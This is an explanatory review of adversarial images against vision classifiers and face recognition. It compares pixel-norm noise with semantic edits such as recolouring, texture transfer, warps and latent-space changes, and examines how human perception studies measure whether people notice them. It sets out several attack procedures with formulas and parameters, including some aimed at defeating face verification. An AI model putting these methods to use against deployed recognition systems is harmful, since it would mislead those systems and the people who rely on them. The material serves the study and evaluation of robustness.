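# Human perception of semantic and pixel-level changes in adversarial images

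## Adversarial images and the meanings of "imperceptible"

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered or generated so that a computer vision model misclassifies it while people still see the correct content. The standard example starts with a photograph of a panda, which an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) labels correctly. An attacker uses the classifier's parameters to compute faint noise and adds it to the photograph. The classifier then labels the image "gibbon", although a person still sees the same panda. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", meaning that the attacker looks for the small change that most disrupts the model's answer. Researchers call the model under attack the victim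 model, and the share of attempted images that it misclassifies the attack success rate.

A colour pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, the intensities of red, green and blue. According to a research post by Google DeepMind (2024), an attack can succeed without changing any of these numbers by more than 2. Such noise is a pixel-level change, which corresponds to nothing in the scene that a person could name. A semantic change alters a nameable property such as colour, texture, shape or lighting. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a background wall, which looks natural in many colours, whereas a person or the sky looks natural in only a few. An attacker who recolours the wall relies on people overlooking the edit because it fits the scene. This is called an unrestricted attack because the attacker usually sets no limit on how far the pixel values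 move.

### Why human perception is part of the definition

A model's answer is a mistake only by some standard. If an attacker paints over a cat until it has become a dog, "dog" is the right answer. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, therefore writes the condition as

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x),

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, f the label that the model gives and g the true label, for which Borji relies on human experts. Nothing in this formula limits how visible the alteration may be. Most of the literature adds such a limit. In the version of Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, the model must label x correctly, it must label x′ incorrectly, and a distance D(x, x′) must not exceed a threshold ε. The distance is there to stand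 in for the human eye.

Sharif and colleagues defend the limit on security grounds, arguing that an adversarial input is dangerous because people do not recognise it as one. An airport guard who notices a disguise can stop the person wearing it. Borji replies that many systems run at a scale where nobody inspects the inputs, so an attacker can submit an obviously altered picture undetected. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed the scenarios that papers on defences use as motivation and found no real-world case in which the attacker needed a completely undetectable change. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

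There is also a logical objection to requiring that adversarial images be imperceptible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that no such image could work on people, because changing a person's answer means changing what that person perceives. Their definition requires only that the image cause a mistake. Borji objects that this departs from the formula most of the field uses, which limits the distance from the original image, and that an effect on people is less surprising when the attacker may make visible changes.

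### Norms and what they measure

The distance D is nearly always a norm, a formula that turns a list of numbers into a single size. Here the list holds the differences between the altered image and the original, one for each colour value of each pixel. For a list v with n entries the general formula is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Papers on adversarial images use three versions of the Lp distance, which *Adversarial Examples* (2018) sets out. L0 counts the pixel values that changed. Authors often describe it as the number of altered pixels, but one colour pixel holds three values. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, and it can stay small when many pixels change a little. L∞, or L-infinity, is the largest change to any single value, however many others change.

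A norm-bounded attack must keep one of these numbers under a fixed limit. With L∞, this limit is the perturbation budget, written ε and usually given as a fraction of 255. At ε = 8/255, no colour value may change by more than 8 levels.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, which most software rescales from 0–255 to 0–1. If one attacker moves every value up or down by 4 levels (4/255, or about 0.0157), the L2 norm of the change is √150,528 × 0.0157, or about 6.1. If a second attacker recolours a wall that fills a fifth of the picture, raising red by 40 levels and lowering green and blue by 40, about 30,100 values change by 40/255 (about 0.157) each. The L2 norm of that change is √30,100 × 0.157, or about 27.

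| Measure | Noise: 4 levels on every value | Recoloured wall: 40 levels over a fifth of the image |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (values changed) | 150,528 | about 30,100 |
| L2 | 6.1 | 27 |
| L∞ | 0.016 | 0.157 |

The recoloured wall is a change ten times larger than the noise by L∞ and more than four times larger by L2, but smaller by L0. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows the noise and rules out the wall, even though the recoloured wall may look natural. If the second attacker had instead scattered the same 40-level changes over a random fifth of the pixels, all three norms would be unchanged, but the picture would be covered in coloured speckle. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a basic defect of the norms, which ignore the spatial relationships between pixels and give every change the same weight.

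Sharif and colleagues examined whether a norm can replace human judgments of similarity by asking whether a small norm is necessary for two images to look alike, and whether it is sufficient. It is not necessary, because slightly shifting and rotating a thumbnail of a dog or a horse leaves it looking much the same but changes nearly every value in the image, with an L∞ distance of at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. To show that a small norm is not sufficient either, they built counterexamples, including digits that people misread after a change to about 4% of the pixels. They add that this does not show that the changes in earlier adversarial images are visible, only that a small norm cannot guarantee that they are imperceptible.

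Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* that the two failures harm defenders in different ways. If people cannot see a change outside the limit, a defender who trusts the limit will not prepare for a real attack. If people readily see a change inside it, the defender spends effort on an attack that human inspection would catch. Choosing a better ε does not fix both failures, because how large a change must be before people notice it depends on the kind of change.

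Some recent papers avoid the word "imperceptible." *RAID* (2025), which presents a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports budgets from 8/255 to 32/255 and two automated distance scores. It does not call any of the changes imperceptible, because a low score is evidence of low measured distortion, not of what people can see.

### Four properties under one word

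*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) notes that researchers still disagree about what imperceptibility requires. Some definitions require the noise to be invisible, while others allow a visible patch on part of the image. Much of this disagreement is resolved once we specify what viewers are shown and what they are asked. Papers use "imperceptible" for at least four properties.

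In the strictest sense, a change to an image is imperceptible if a viewer who can compare the altered image with the original cannot tell them apart. Gilmer and colleagues prefer the word "indistinguishable" for this because it implies a comparison. They stress that indistinguishability is a matter of degree and depends on how long people look and how much they want to find a difference. Difference detection means noticing that an altered image differs from its original when both are available.

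Perceived realness is a judgement about whether a single image looks like an unmodified photograph. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "non-suspicious" for an input that a person would take for real. In their taxonomy, the attacker may produce any such input and doesn't have to stay close to an original. A mask that makes one face look like another would qualify as long as nobody can tell that it is a mask. Fazlija and colleagues measure realness by asking people to rate altered and unaltered images for signs of modification. The attack passes if the average ratings for the two groups differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, which they set at 0.2 on a scale from −2 to +2. They use ordinary photographs from the same collection as the standard, rather than an ideal of photorealism, because old, low-resolution pictures look odd to modern viewers even when unaltered.

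Label preservation is a weaker condition, requiring only that people still assign the altered image to its original class. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match may crop or re-film the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers notice the damage but don't mind, because they can still watch the fight. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a paper on medical scans, gives a similar definition of imperceptibility, requiring that a human observer's classification and localisation of what the scan shows stay the same.

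The last property is having no influence on what people report seeing. A change may leave the label intact when people have plenty of time to look, but still shift their answers slightly when they have to be quick or guess. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial noise could shift the answers of people who saw a picture for a fraction of a second. They made the noise strong enough to notice on the screen but weak enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the right animal.

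In a photograph of a wooden chair in front of a cream wall, an attacker might turn the wall pale green so that the victim model no longer classifies the image as "chair". Anyone with normal colour vision can see the change when the two versions are side by side, so the edit fails the test of no visible difference. However, green walls are common, so someone who has never seen the room and views only the green version will take it for a real photograph if the new colour respects the edges and shadows of the old one. The correct label is also unchanged, since the object is plainly a chair. Only an experiment could show whether the green wall makes people slightly slower or less accurate at naming the chair when the image is flashed briefly. If the attacker had instead turned a blue sky magenta, the correct label would again be unchanged, but few people would take the picture for an unedited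 photograph.

If people could not tell an altered image from its original under any conditions, they would also rate it as equally real, give it the same label and answer every question about it in the same way. Neither the weaker properties nor a casual failure to notice a difference guarantees any of this, because a change that people miss in one relaxed viewing may still slightly affect their responses over hundreds of trials.

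Definitions in current papers do not always keep these meanings apart. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) first describes an adversarial example as a "naturally-looking" input, which concerns realness, and then describes pairs that seem identical to the human eye. The difference matters little for small noise, but the green wall fits only one of the two descriptions. *SoK* (2024) keeps the situations of Gilmer and colleagues distinct and adds to each a judge with human-like abilities who sorts inputs into adversarial and benign. Perfect indistinguishability is then an ideal, and a looser notion of stealth is used in practice.

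### The tasks that measure them

Side-by-side rating measures how visible an alteration is when viewers can compare it with the original. Fezza and colleagues tested eighteen people, one at a time, in a calibrated test room. The original was always on the left of the screen and the altered image on the right. After each pair, the viewer had about five seconds to grade the alteration as 5 (imperceptible), 4 (perceptible but not annoying), 3 (slightly annoying), 2 (annoying) or 1 (very annoying). An image's mean opinion score is the average of its grades. This average can hide disagreement among viewers. If nine people answer "imperceptible" and nine answer "perceptible but not annoying", the score is 4.5, close to the top of the scale, although half the viewers saw the change.

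Sen and colleagues had each participant start from an unaltered photograph and press an arrow key to strengthen the alteration step by step, stopping when the picture became just noticeably different. Participants could go back to the original at any time. This method gives a threshold, called the just noticeable difference, rather than a grade. Psychologists often plot performance against stimulus strength as a full curve, called a psychometric function.

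In a forced-choice test, participants must pick one of the options even when unsure, so the expected score from guessing is known. If they must say which of two pictures was altered, someone who can't see the alteration will be right half the time on average. Over 30 pairs, pure guessing still gives 20 or more correct answers about one time in twenty. Several studies resemble forced choice but let participants avoid choosing, so the expected score from guessing is no longer known. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) asked 26 volunteers which of two face images was perturbed, but also let them answer that both were the same. *IAP* (2025), a study of small altered patches, had 28 people with a background in machine learning choose between left, right, both clean and both adversarial. A viewer who says "both the same" whenever in doubt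 will score far below 50%, even if they are no worse at seeing the alteration than a viewer who guesses. The error rates from these studies therefore reflect both what people could see and how willing they were to guess.

Tests of realness show images one at a time. Fazlija and colleagues gave each participant 50 untouched photographs and 50 altered ones, drawn at random so that a participant would not normally see both versions of the same picture. Participants rated each image on a scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2), which the researchers chose over a binary choice to distinguish mild suspicion from certainty. They also screened participants for colour blindness, since most unrestricted attacks manipulate colour and colour-blind raters would make the attacks seem more effective than they are.

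The natural way to test label preservation is to have people label images without a time limit. Sharif and colleagues showed the originals to one group and the altered images to others, and asked everyone to pick the best of ten labels, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They avoided asking directly how similar two pictures were because pictures can resemble each other in too many ways, such as both containing a lot of blue. If the groups disagree, the images must differ for people, but agreement shows only that the images are probably similar. The pictures with the green wall and the cream wall would count as the same by this measure.

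Timed classification can detect influences too weak to show without time pressure, when people rarely mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues displayed each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed it with ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each to cut visual processing short, and had the viewer press one of two buttons. Because any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, lower accuracy alone would not show that the adversarial pattern was responsible. They therefore added a control in which they flipped the same noise upside down before applying it, which keeps its strength and general texture but destroys its fit to the picture. In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, a viewer might see an aeroplane with noise that pushes models towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. Any consistent lean towards "dog" would then come from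 the noise.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

When people sort single images into altered and unaltered, the hit rate is the share of altered images that they catch. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered images that the same people wrongly call altered, because anyone can reach a 100% hit rate by calling every image altered.

Suppose two viewers each see 100 altered and 100 unaltered photographs. A cautious viewer flags 40 of the altered ones and 10 of the others. A suspicious viewer flags 80 of the altered ones and 60 of the others. The suspicious viewer has twice the hit rate, but is worse at telling the two kinds apart. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such judgements, separates ability from willingness to say "altered" with a measure called sensitivity, or d′ (read "d-prime"):

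d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The cautious viewer's hit rate of 0.4 gives −0.25, and subtracting −1.28 for the false-alarm rate of 0.1 gives a d′ of about 1.0. The suspicious viewer's d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.6. Someone who flags 80 of each kind has a d′ of zero and cannot tell them apart. In a forced choice between two pictures, where a habit of saying "altered" does not help, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 76% correct answers.

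A hit rate doesn't show whether viewers can tell altered pictures from clean ones unless the false-alarm rate is also known. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) attacks models that take in both images and text. Viewers flagged 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16/255, and the authors conclude that the other 58% pass a human check. At 8/255, viewers flagged 27.4%, but their accuracy on clean pictures also fell, which means more false alarms. A hit rate of 42% implies a d′ of about 1.1 if the same viewers flag 10% of the clean pictures, and a d′ of zero if they flag 42%.

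## How semantic attacks edit an image and why their authors expect people to miss the edits

An attacker who recolours or reshapes a scene without limiting the pixel change needs another way to keep the picture acceptable to viewers. Most semantic attacks therefore try versions of one kind of edit until the victim model fails, but restrict the search to edits that the authors consider plausible. The restriction may be a range of natural colours or a penalty on uneven distortion, for example.

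### Shifting all the colours at once

The simplest of these attacks uses the HSV colour space, which describes a pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (how bright it is). Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, add the same number to the hue of every pixel and another number to the saturation, and leave the value unchanged. Red is 0 on the hue scale, green is 1/3 and blue is 2/3, so adding 1/6 to the hue turns a blue sky magenta and green grass cyan.

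The attacker doesn't need access to the model's parameters. They choose random shifts in hue and saturation, check the model's answer and try again, up to 1,000 times. The limit on the saturation shift starts at zero and rises with each trial, because large shifts make a picture grey or garish. Every pixel gets the same shifts because separate random shifts would produce visible noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the attack cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the pictures, the first random hue change was enough to make the classifier wrong.

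Hosseini and Poovendran expect people to cope with the new colours because of shape bias, a finding from psychology that people naming an unfamiliar object give more weight to its shape than to properties such as size or texture. Their formal condition matches Borji's, except that the human visual system replaces the true label. They explain it as requiring both images to show the same object, which is label preservation. Shape bias is a reasonable basis for expecting this, since people can still recognise an aeroplane against a magenta sky. But they also write that "the perturbation is not visible", and shape bias doesn't support this, because a viewer can name the aeroplane and still find the sky strange. Researchers who proposed later attacks disagreed that the change is invisible. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) call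 the colour-shifted images easy for people to distinguish.

### Recolouring by region

Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, attribute the unnatural colours to a uniform shift applied regardless of what the picture shows. Their attack first uses a segmentation network to assign each pixel to one of 150 types of region. They treat people, sky, vegetation and water as sensitive, because odd colours there would attract attention. The attack then works in the Lab colour space, which separates lightness (L) from a green-to-red scale (a) and a blue-to-yellow scale (b), and it leaves the lightness unchanged.

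The attacker leaves the colours of people in the image unchanged. For sky and water, the attacker draws random colour shifts from a range that leads towards greenish blue, and for vegetation from one that leads towards yellowish green. These ranges come from research on colouring grey pictures, which drew on the colours that people recommend for each kind of object. Walls, curtains and everything else may take any colour. If the model's output is still correct, the attacker draws new shifts at slightly greater strength.

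Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues count a change as unnoticeable if viewers see the same shapes in the same arrangement and the colours look natural. This definition combines recognisable content with perceived realness, so the green wall can meet it.

Protecting the sensitive regions cost the attack very little. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, images made to fool one classifier also fooled a second one 34.8% of the time, against 36.2% for a version of the attack without protected regions. The uniform colour shift reached 54.0%, which the authors attribute to its larger changes over the whole picture. (They call the uniform shift "SemanticAdv", a name that a different attack on faces also bears.)

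ColorFool supports its claim of naturalness with NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality without needing the original for comparison. On ImageNet, ColorFool's images scored 5.24 and the unedited photographs scored 5.23. The version without protected regions also scored 5.24, although ColorFool describes its colours as unrealistic, so NIMA evidently does not detect the kind of oddity that the protected regions are meant to prevent.

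Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack, cAdv, recolours a photograph without relying on a hand-picked list of sensitive regions. It discards the photograph's colours, keeps its lightness, and passes that to a network trained to colour grey pictures. The network also accepts hints, which are small patches of colour, and a mask that marks where they belong. The attacker keeps the network fixed and adjusts the hints and mask in small steps, each computed to move the victim classifier towards a chosen wrong class. Because the network learned from real photographs to follow object boundaries and keep neighbouring colours consistent, the authors expect even large changes to look natural. When they altered the network's parameters instead, the colours became unrealistic. One resulting image showed a car on a blue road, which the classifier labelled as a tench, a kind of fish.

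The colourisation network also provides a measure of which colours are free to change. It assigns each pixel a probability for every possible colour, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how spread out they are. A pixel that is 97% likely to be grey and 3% likely to be brown has an entropy of about 0.2 bits, while one with eight equally likely colours has 3 bits. Bhattad and colleagues sort the picture's colours into eight clusters and take 50 hints of the true colour from the four clusters with the lowest average entropy. A road therefore tends to stay grey, while an umbrella may change colour. Adding hints keeps the result closer to the original up to a point, but with 500 it was hard to match the hints and fool the model at the same time, and the search often produced unrealistic colours.

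Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, object that ColorFool depends on its authors' intuition about what people find odd, and that cAdv rules out too many changes. They collected real colours instead. From a set of labelled scenes they built a library with 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of region. The attacker draws one distribution for every region in the photograph and combines them, in proportion to the areas of the regions, into a target palette. A single formula then recolours every pixel:

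x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H.

Here x is the pixel's colour, μ the average colour of the photograph and μ_H the average colour of the target palette. The 3 × 3 matrix T adjusts the spread of the colours to match the target. Because T is the same everywhere, two regions that start out the same colour end up the same colour. The method therefore controls the overall palette more closely than the colour of any one region, and it does not guarantee that the sky receives sky colours.

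The attacker tests 50 random palettes on a substitute model that he controls and uses in place of the real victim. He keeps the most damaging palette, fine-tunes the entries of T by at most 0.2, and repeats the procedure ten times to find the best result. This wider freedom raised the average success rate across ordinary classifiers to 54.5%, at least 15 percentage points above the earlier colour attacks.

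Yuan and colleagues make the boldest claim about perception in this group, that "global uniform changes in images are usually imperceptible" and that changing only an image's colour goes unnoticed. The uniform hue shift is such a change, yet Bhattad's group and ColorFool both consider its results visibly wrong. Yuan and colleagues also describe their recolourings as significant modifications that still look natural. Their formal condition requires only that the altered image be natural, so the claim about imperceptibility makes most sense as a claim that the image looks real.

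### Borrowed textures and small warps

A second attack by Bhattad and colleagues, tAdv, adds texture from another photograph. The attacker picks a picture from the wrong class that the model is meant to output, preferably one that an image network already represents much like the original photograph. The network computes thousands of features for each picture, such as responses to stripes or grain. A table called a Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of features occurs together, summed over all positions. The matrix describes texture because the sum discards where each feature occurs.

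The attacker then changes the photograph's pixels to reduce

α × (difference between the Gram matrices) + β × (error on the wrong class),

with α = 250 and β = 0.001 in the main experiments. Programs that repaint a photograph in the style of an artist usually add a term that preserves the content, but tAdv has none. Its authors rely on a well-matched source picture, a correction for variation in the photograph's own Gram matrix, and an early stop after 14 optimisation steps. If the process runs unchecked, the photograph turns into something like a painting. A heavier weight on texture makes the attack succeed more often and the change easier to see, and textures from randomly chosen pictures were "clearly perceptible" by the authors' own account.

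The stAdv attack, introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), bends an image slightly and leaves its colours and textures alone. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a point in the original that is a small displacement (Δu, Δv) away. If that point falls between pixels, the new value is a weighted average of the four nearest ones. At an edge where the values drop from 200 to 100, a displacement of a quarter of a pixel towards the darker side gives 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 100 = 175, a change of 25 levels. In the middle of a plain wall, the same displacement changes nothing, so the changes are concentrated along edges and in detailed areas.

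The search minimises L_adv + τL_flow, where L_adv falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer and τ is 0.05. The second term adds up, over all pairs of adjacent pixels p and q,

√((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²).

This sum is zero if every pixel moves by the same amount, however far, so it penalises uneven movement, which would make a straight line wobble. Xiao and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out, as Sharif's group does, that a slightly shifted photograph looks unchanged.

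They write that humans can hardly distinguish altered versions of small colour pictures from the originals. This is a claim about detecting differences, and it depends on the warp being small and smooth. For handwritten digits, they argue that people barely notice the bending because real handwriting bends in similar ways. This argument is about plausibility, so it would apply even to a digit that differed visibly from its original.

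### Editing through a generative model

*SemanticAdv* applies the idea to attributes that everyone has words for. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, start from a network that can redraw a portrait with one attribute changed, for instance with blonde hair instead of black. The first half of the network turns the portrait into a grid of features, and the second half turns features back into a picture. The attacker computes one grid for the old attribute and one for the new, and blends them:

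f* = β ⊙ f_old + (1 − β) ⊙ f_new.

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and every entry of β lies between 0 and 1. The search adjusts β until a face-verification system matches the portrait to a different, chosen person, while a smoothness penalty discourages jumps in β between neighbouring positions. In a test on a commercial verification service, images prepared without querying it succeeded 67.7% of the time.

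Qiu and colleagues expect the result to resemble both portraits, since it lies between them. They also reason that changing a single attribute keeps the image close to the data manifold, the tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements that real photographs occupy. This is an argument only that the image will look real, since anyone who knew the original would see the new hair. It also doesn't account for how much freedom β gives the attacker. Changing a hair colour takes one number, but β has a separate weight for every position and feature, and they found that a version with a single blending weight worked less well. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from patterns that don't correspond to any attribute.

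More recent attacks alter an image's latent code, a compressed representation from which a generative model can rebuild the picture. Fazlija and colleagues summarise the reasoning as being that a minor change to the code corresponds to a higher-level change in the picture, so the decoded image should differ in content instead of carrying noise. DiffAttack and ACA do this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. AdvPP, a probabilistic attack by Zhang and colleagues, also uses a diffusion model. ACA limits the norm of the change to the latent code, but Fazlija and colleagues still count such attacks as unrestricted because the limit is meant to keep the image realistic and does not limit how much the pixels change.

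BoundStyle, an attack on face recognition, is a clear example of a latent-space attack, although its generator is StyleGAN3 and not a diffusion model. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) first find a latent code l that reproduces the given photograph almost exactly. They add a change δ to it, decode l + δ into a new face, and measure how similar the recognition system finds this face to another photograph of the same person. They adjust δ over 30 steps to reduce the similarity, scaling δ back whenever its length exceeds a chosen limit. A viewer could name the main directions of change, which included an older or younger appearance, different lighting and a turned head.

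Keeping an edited image realistic does not guarantee that it keeps its label, at least when the label is a person's identity. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people whether two pictures showed the same person. The participants answered correctly for about 85% of unedited pairs, but for only 64.8% of pairs with BoundStyle's smallest edits and 33.2% of pairs with its largest.

### The shared argument and its premises

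Most of these designs are based on the same argument. People judge a picture by whether its content makes sense, so they should notice a plausible edit, which produces another sensible picture, less readily than pixel noise, which no real scene would produce. Hosseini and Poovendran make the point about noise, writing that small perturbations are artificial and leave images "somewhat distinguishable from natural images". Qiu's appeal to the data manifold and ColorFool's colour ranges reflect the point about edits.

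The claim about how people judge pictures is empirical, and it is most believable for someone who looks briefly at an unfamiliar photograph. If the viewer can also see the original, it no longer matters that both versions are sensible. The argument can therefore support a conclusion about whether people think an edited image looks real, but not about whether they can tell it from the original. Of the attacks above, only the warps come with a separate reason to expect people to miss the edits in a direct comparison, because the displacements are small.

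Each attack also has to be tested separately to find out whether its edits look plausible. The constraints stand in for human judgement, and the search for a misclassification can favour edits that meet them but look wrong to people. When Bhattad and colleagues let the colourisation network change freely, the colours it produced were often typical of the wrong class, such as green for a golf cart or the blue of the sea for a fish. So even if random recolourings look fine to people on average, the ones an attacker keeps because they fool a classifier may look odd, with colours that belong to a different scene.

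Noise computed to mislead a classifier takes an image off the data manifold, since cameras do not produce such patterns, but the change can be too small for anyone to see. If no colour value moves by more than 2 levels out of 255, the panda makes as much sense as it did before. The argument works only if the noise is strong enough to look wrong to people. Without a stated strength for the noise and a stated size for the edit, it is impossible to say which one people will notice less.

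Fazlija and colleagues require these assumptions to be checked. Under their definition, an unrestricted adversarial image must preserve the label and pass their realness test. Using a colour range or a generative model may help an image pass the test, but it is not evidence that the image is imperceptible.

### Noise placed where vision is weak

Other researchers keep the pixel noise but try to put it where people see poorly. The SSAH attack puts it in fine detail, which corresponds to high spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is the rate at which a pattern varies across the picture, so the gradual shading of a sky has a low frequency and single-pixel speckle has a high one. Textured regions can also hide noise, because speckle that would stand out against a clear sky is hard to see in gravel.

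A third option is to look for changes in pixel values that affect the classifier as much as possible and the perceived colour as little as possible. An attacker can do this by minimising CIEDE2000, a formula for the difference between two colours that is designed to agree with the human eye and is widely used to check screens and printed materials. According to Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, people generally cannot see a difference below 1. They can see one between 1 and 2 on close inspection and between 2 and 10 at a glance, while above 10 the colours count as simply different. On this scale, the difference between a cream wall and a pale green one would be visible at a glance.

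Rony and colleagues minimise D(x + δ, x) subject to the model misclassifying x + δ, where δ is the noise and D can be any of several distances. Besides CIEDE2000, they use LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network computes for the two images. At each step, their program compares the model's score for the correct class with its highest score for any other class. While the model still classifies the image correctly, the program gives more weight to causing a misclassification. Once the model misclassifies the image, the program lowers that weight so that reducing the distance takes priority.

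The CIEDE2000 thresholds apply to a pair of colours, but the attack minimises a total over the whole image, so a low total does not guarantee that the colour difference at every pixel stays below 1. The formula also does not account for a pixel's neighbours. Even so, the reasoning behind perceptually shaped noise is simpler than the argument for semantic edits, because it depends on facts about what people's eyes can resolve rather than a theory of what makes sense to them. The noise is also meant to meet the strictest standard, no visible difference from the original.

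### The frequencies of edits and noise

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues observed that norm-bounded attacks produce mostly high-frequency changes and colour attacks mostly low-frequency ones. They give this as a reason why colour attacks are harder for software to detect. Their detection method compared the classifier's outputs before and after simple filters, such as JPEG compression, with a threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. On photographs of scenes, it caught 95% of the images from a standard norm-bounded attack but only 25% of ColorFool's. They report such results as "undetectability", but these figures measure detection by software and don't show whether people notice the changes.

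Shapira and colleagues directly measured the frequencies of the changes made by two attacks on face recognition. They subtracted each original image from its edited version and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into wave patterns of increasing fineness. For BoundStyle, more than 90% of the energy of the difference lay within a radius of about 15 from the zero frequency. For DiffPrivate, which edits faces through a diffusion model, the radius was about 30. Both attacks make semantic edits, so these results don't show how semantic edits compare with pure noise.

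The authors conclude that DiffPrivate adds imperceptible noise to its visible edits, and further tests support this. Methods that remove noise raised the recognition system's accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points against DiffPrivate, but by no more than 6 against BoundStyle. Training on pixel noise raised accuracy by up to 9.3 points against DiffPrivate, but changed it by only about one point, up or down, against BoundStyle. An attack that works through a generative model can therefore succeed partly because of noise that viewers never see. The visible edit can then be milder than it would have to be to fool the model without the noise, and people's ratings of the picture would understate how noticeable semantic editing is.

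## Whether attack papers measured human judgement

Many researchers whose claims depend on people overlooking a plausible edit never tested whether people do. Fazlija and colleagues sorted sixteen papers on unrestricted attacks by their method of assessing image quality. Three contain no assessment: Hosseini and Poovendran's paper on hue shifts, one by Joshi and colleagues (2019) and one by Xiang and colleagues (2022). Six use only automated metrics: ColorFool, DiffAttack (J. Chen and colleagues, 2025), ACA (Z. Chen and colleagues, 2023), and papers by X. Chen and colleagues (2023), Na, Ji and Kim (2022) and Yang, Song and Wu (2021). The other seven use human raters: the papers by Bhattad's and Qiu's groups, AdvPP (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and papers by Song and colleagues (2018), Sharif and colleagues (2019), F. Liu and colleagues (2023) and Dai and colleagues (2025).

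ColorFool's place in this sorting fits its evidence for naturalness, a score from the NIMA network. If the sorting is also right about Hosseini and Poovendran, they measured nothing to support their statement that the perturbation is not visible. The three groups omit Natural Color Fool, which makes one of the boldest claims about perception and whose attack Fazlija's group later tested on people. The sorting takes up a few sentences in a related-work section that doesn't explain how the papers were found, so seven out of sixteen is not an estimate for the whole field.

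Fazlija and colleagues write that none of the seven human studies offers "statistically significant insights". This criticism is puzzling, because a significant difference between altered and real images would count against an attack. Their list of what these studies typically omit is more useful. It includes who the participants were, what they earned, how long they took, how large the effects were, how the researchers chose the sample size, and whether they screened participants or checked their attention. Fazlija and colleagues do not say which study omits which item.

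### Claims of naturalness in attacks on physical objects

The record is worse for physical attacks, which use printed patches, painted vehicles and similar objects to fool a model through a camera. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, a benchmark from 2023, list 49 such papers in their supplement. They record whether each one claims that its attack looks natural or stealthy, and how its authors tested this. Such claims became more common, rising from 7 of the 22 papers before 2020 to 13 of the 27 from 2020 onwards. (Li and colleagues give the earlier share as 21%, but 7 out of 22 is 32%.)

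Of the 20 papers that claim naturalness, 14 have no evaluation of it in the tables, and one, on the SPAA attack, compares automated scores. Only five tested people. One of these, on the MeshAdv attack, asked them to name the object, which measures label preservation rather than naturalness.

The remaining four papers asked people about naturalness. AdvCam had participants choose between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic". DAS had participants score painted camouflage from 1 to 10. Hu and colleagues had people rank patches by naturalness, but the top-ranked patch may still look out of place. According to the tables, only TnTs had people compare the adversarial patches with real images.

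The two reviews seem to disagree about AGN, a 2019 attack by Sharif's group. Li and colleagues record no claim of naturalness and no evaluation for it, but Fazlija and colleagues count what appears to be the same paper among those that used human raters.

### Why authors relied on pixel norms

Papers on norm-bounded attacks have usually used the norm as a proxy for human judgement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. Of these 27, about 20% assumed without evidence that norms match human perception well, 50% used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

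The count is old and covers only highly cited papers, so it does not describe current practice. Later authors were most likely to copy these papers, however, and half of the papers had followed earlier ones, so there may be a long chain of citations in which no paper measured human judgement.

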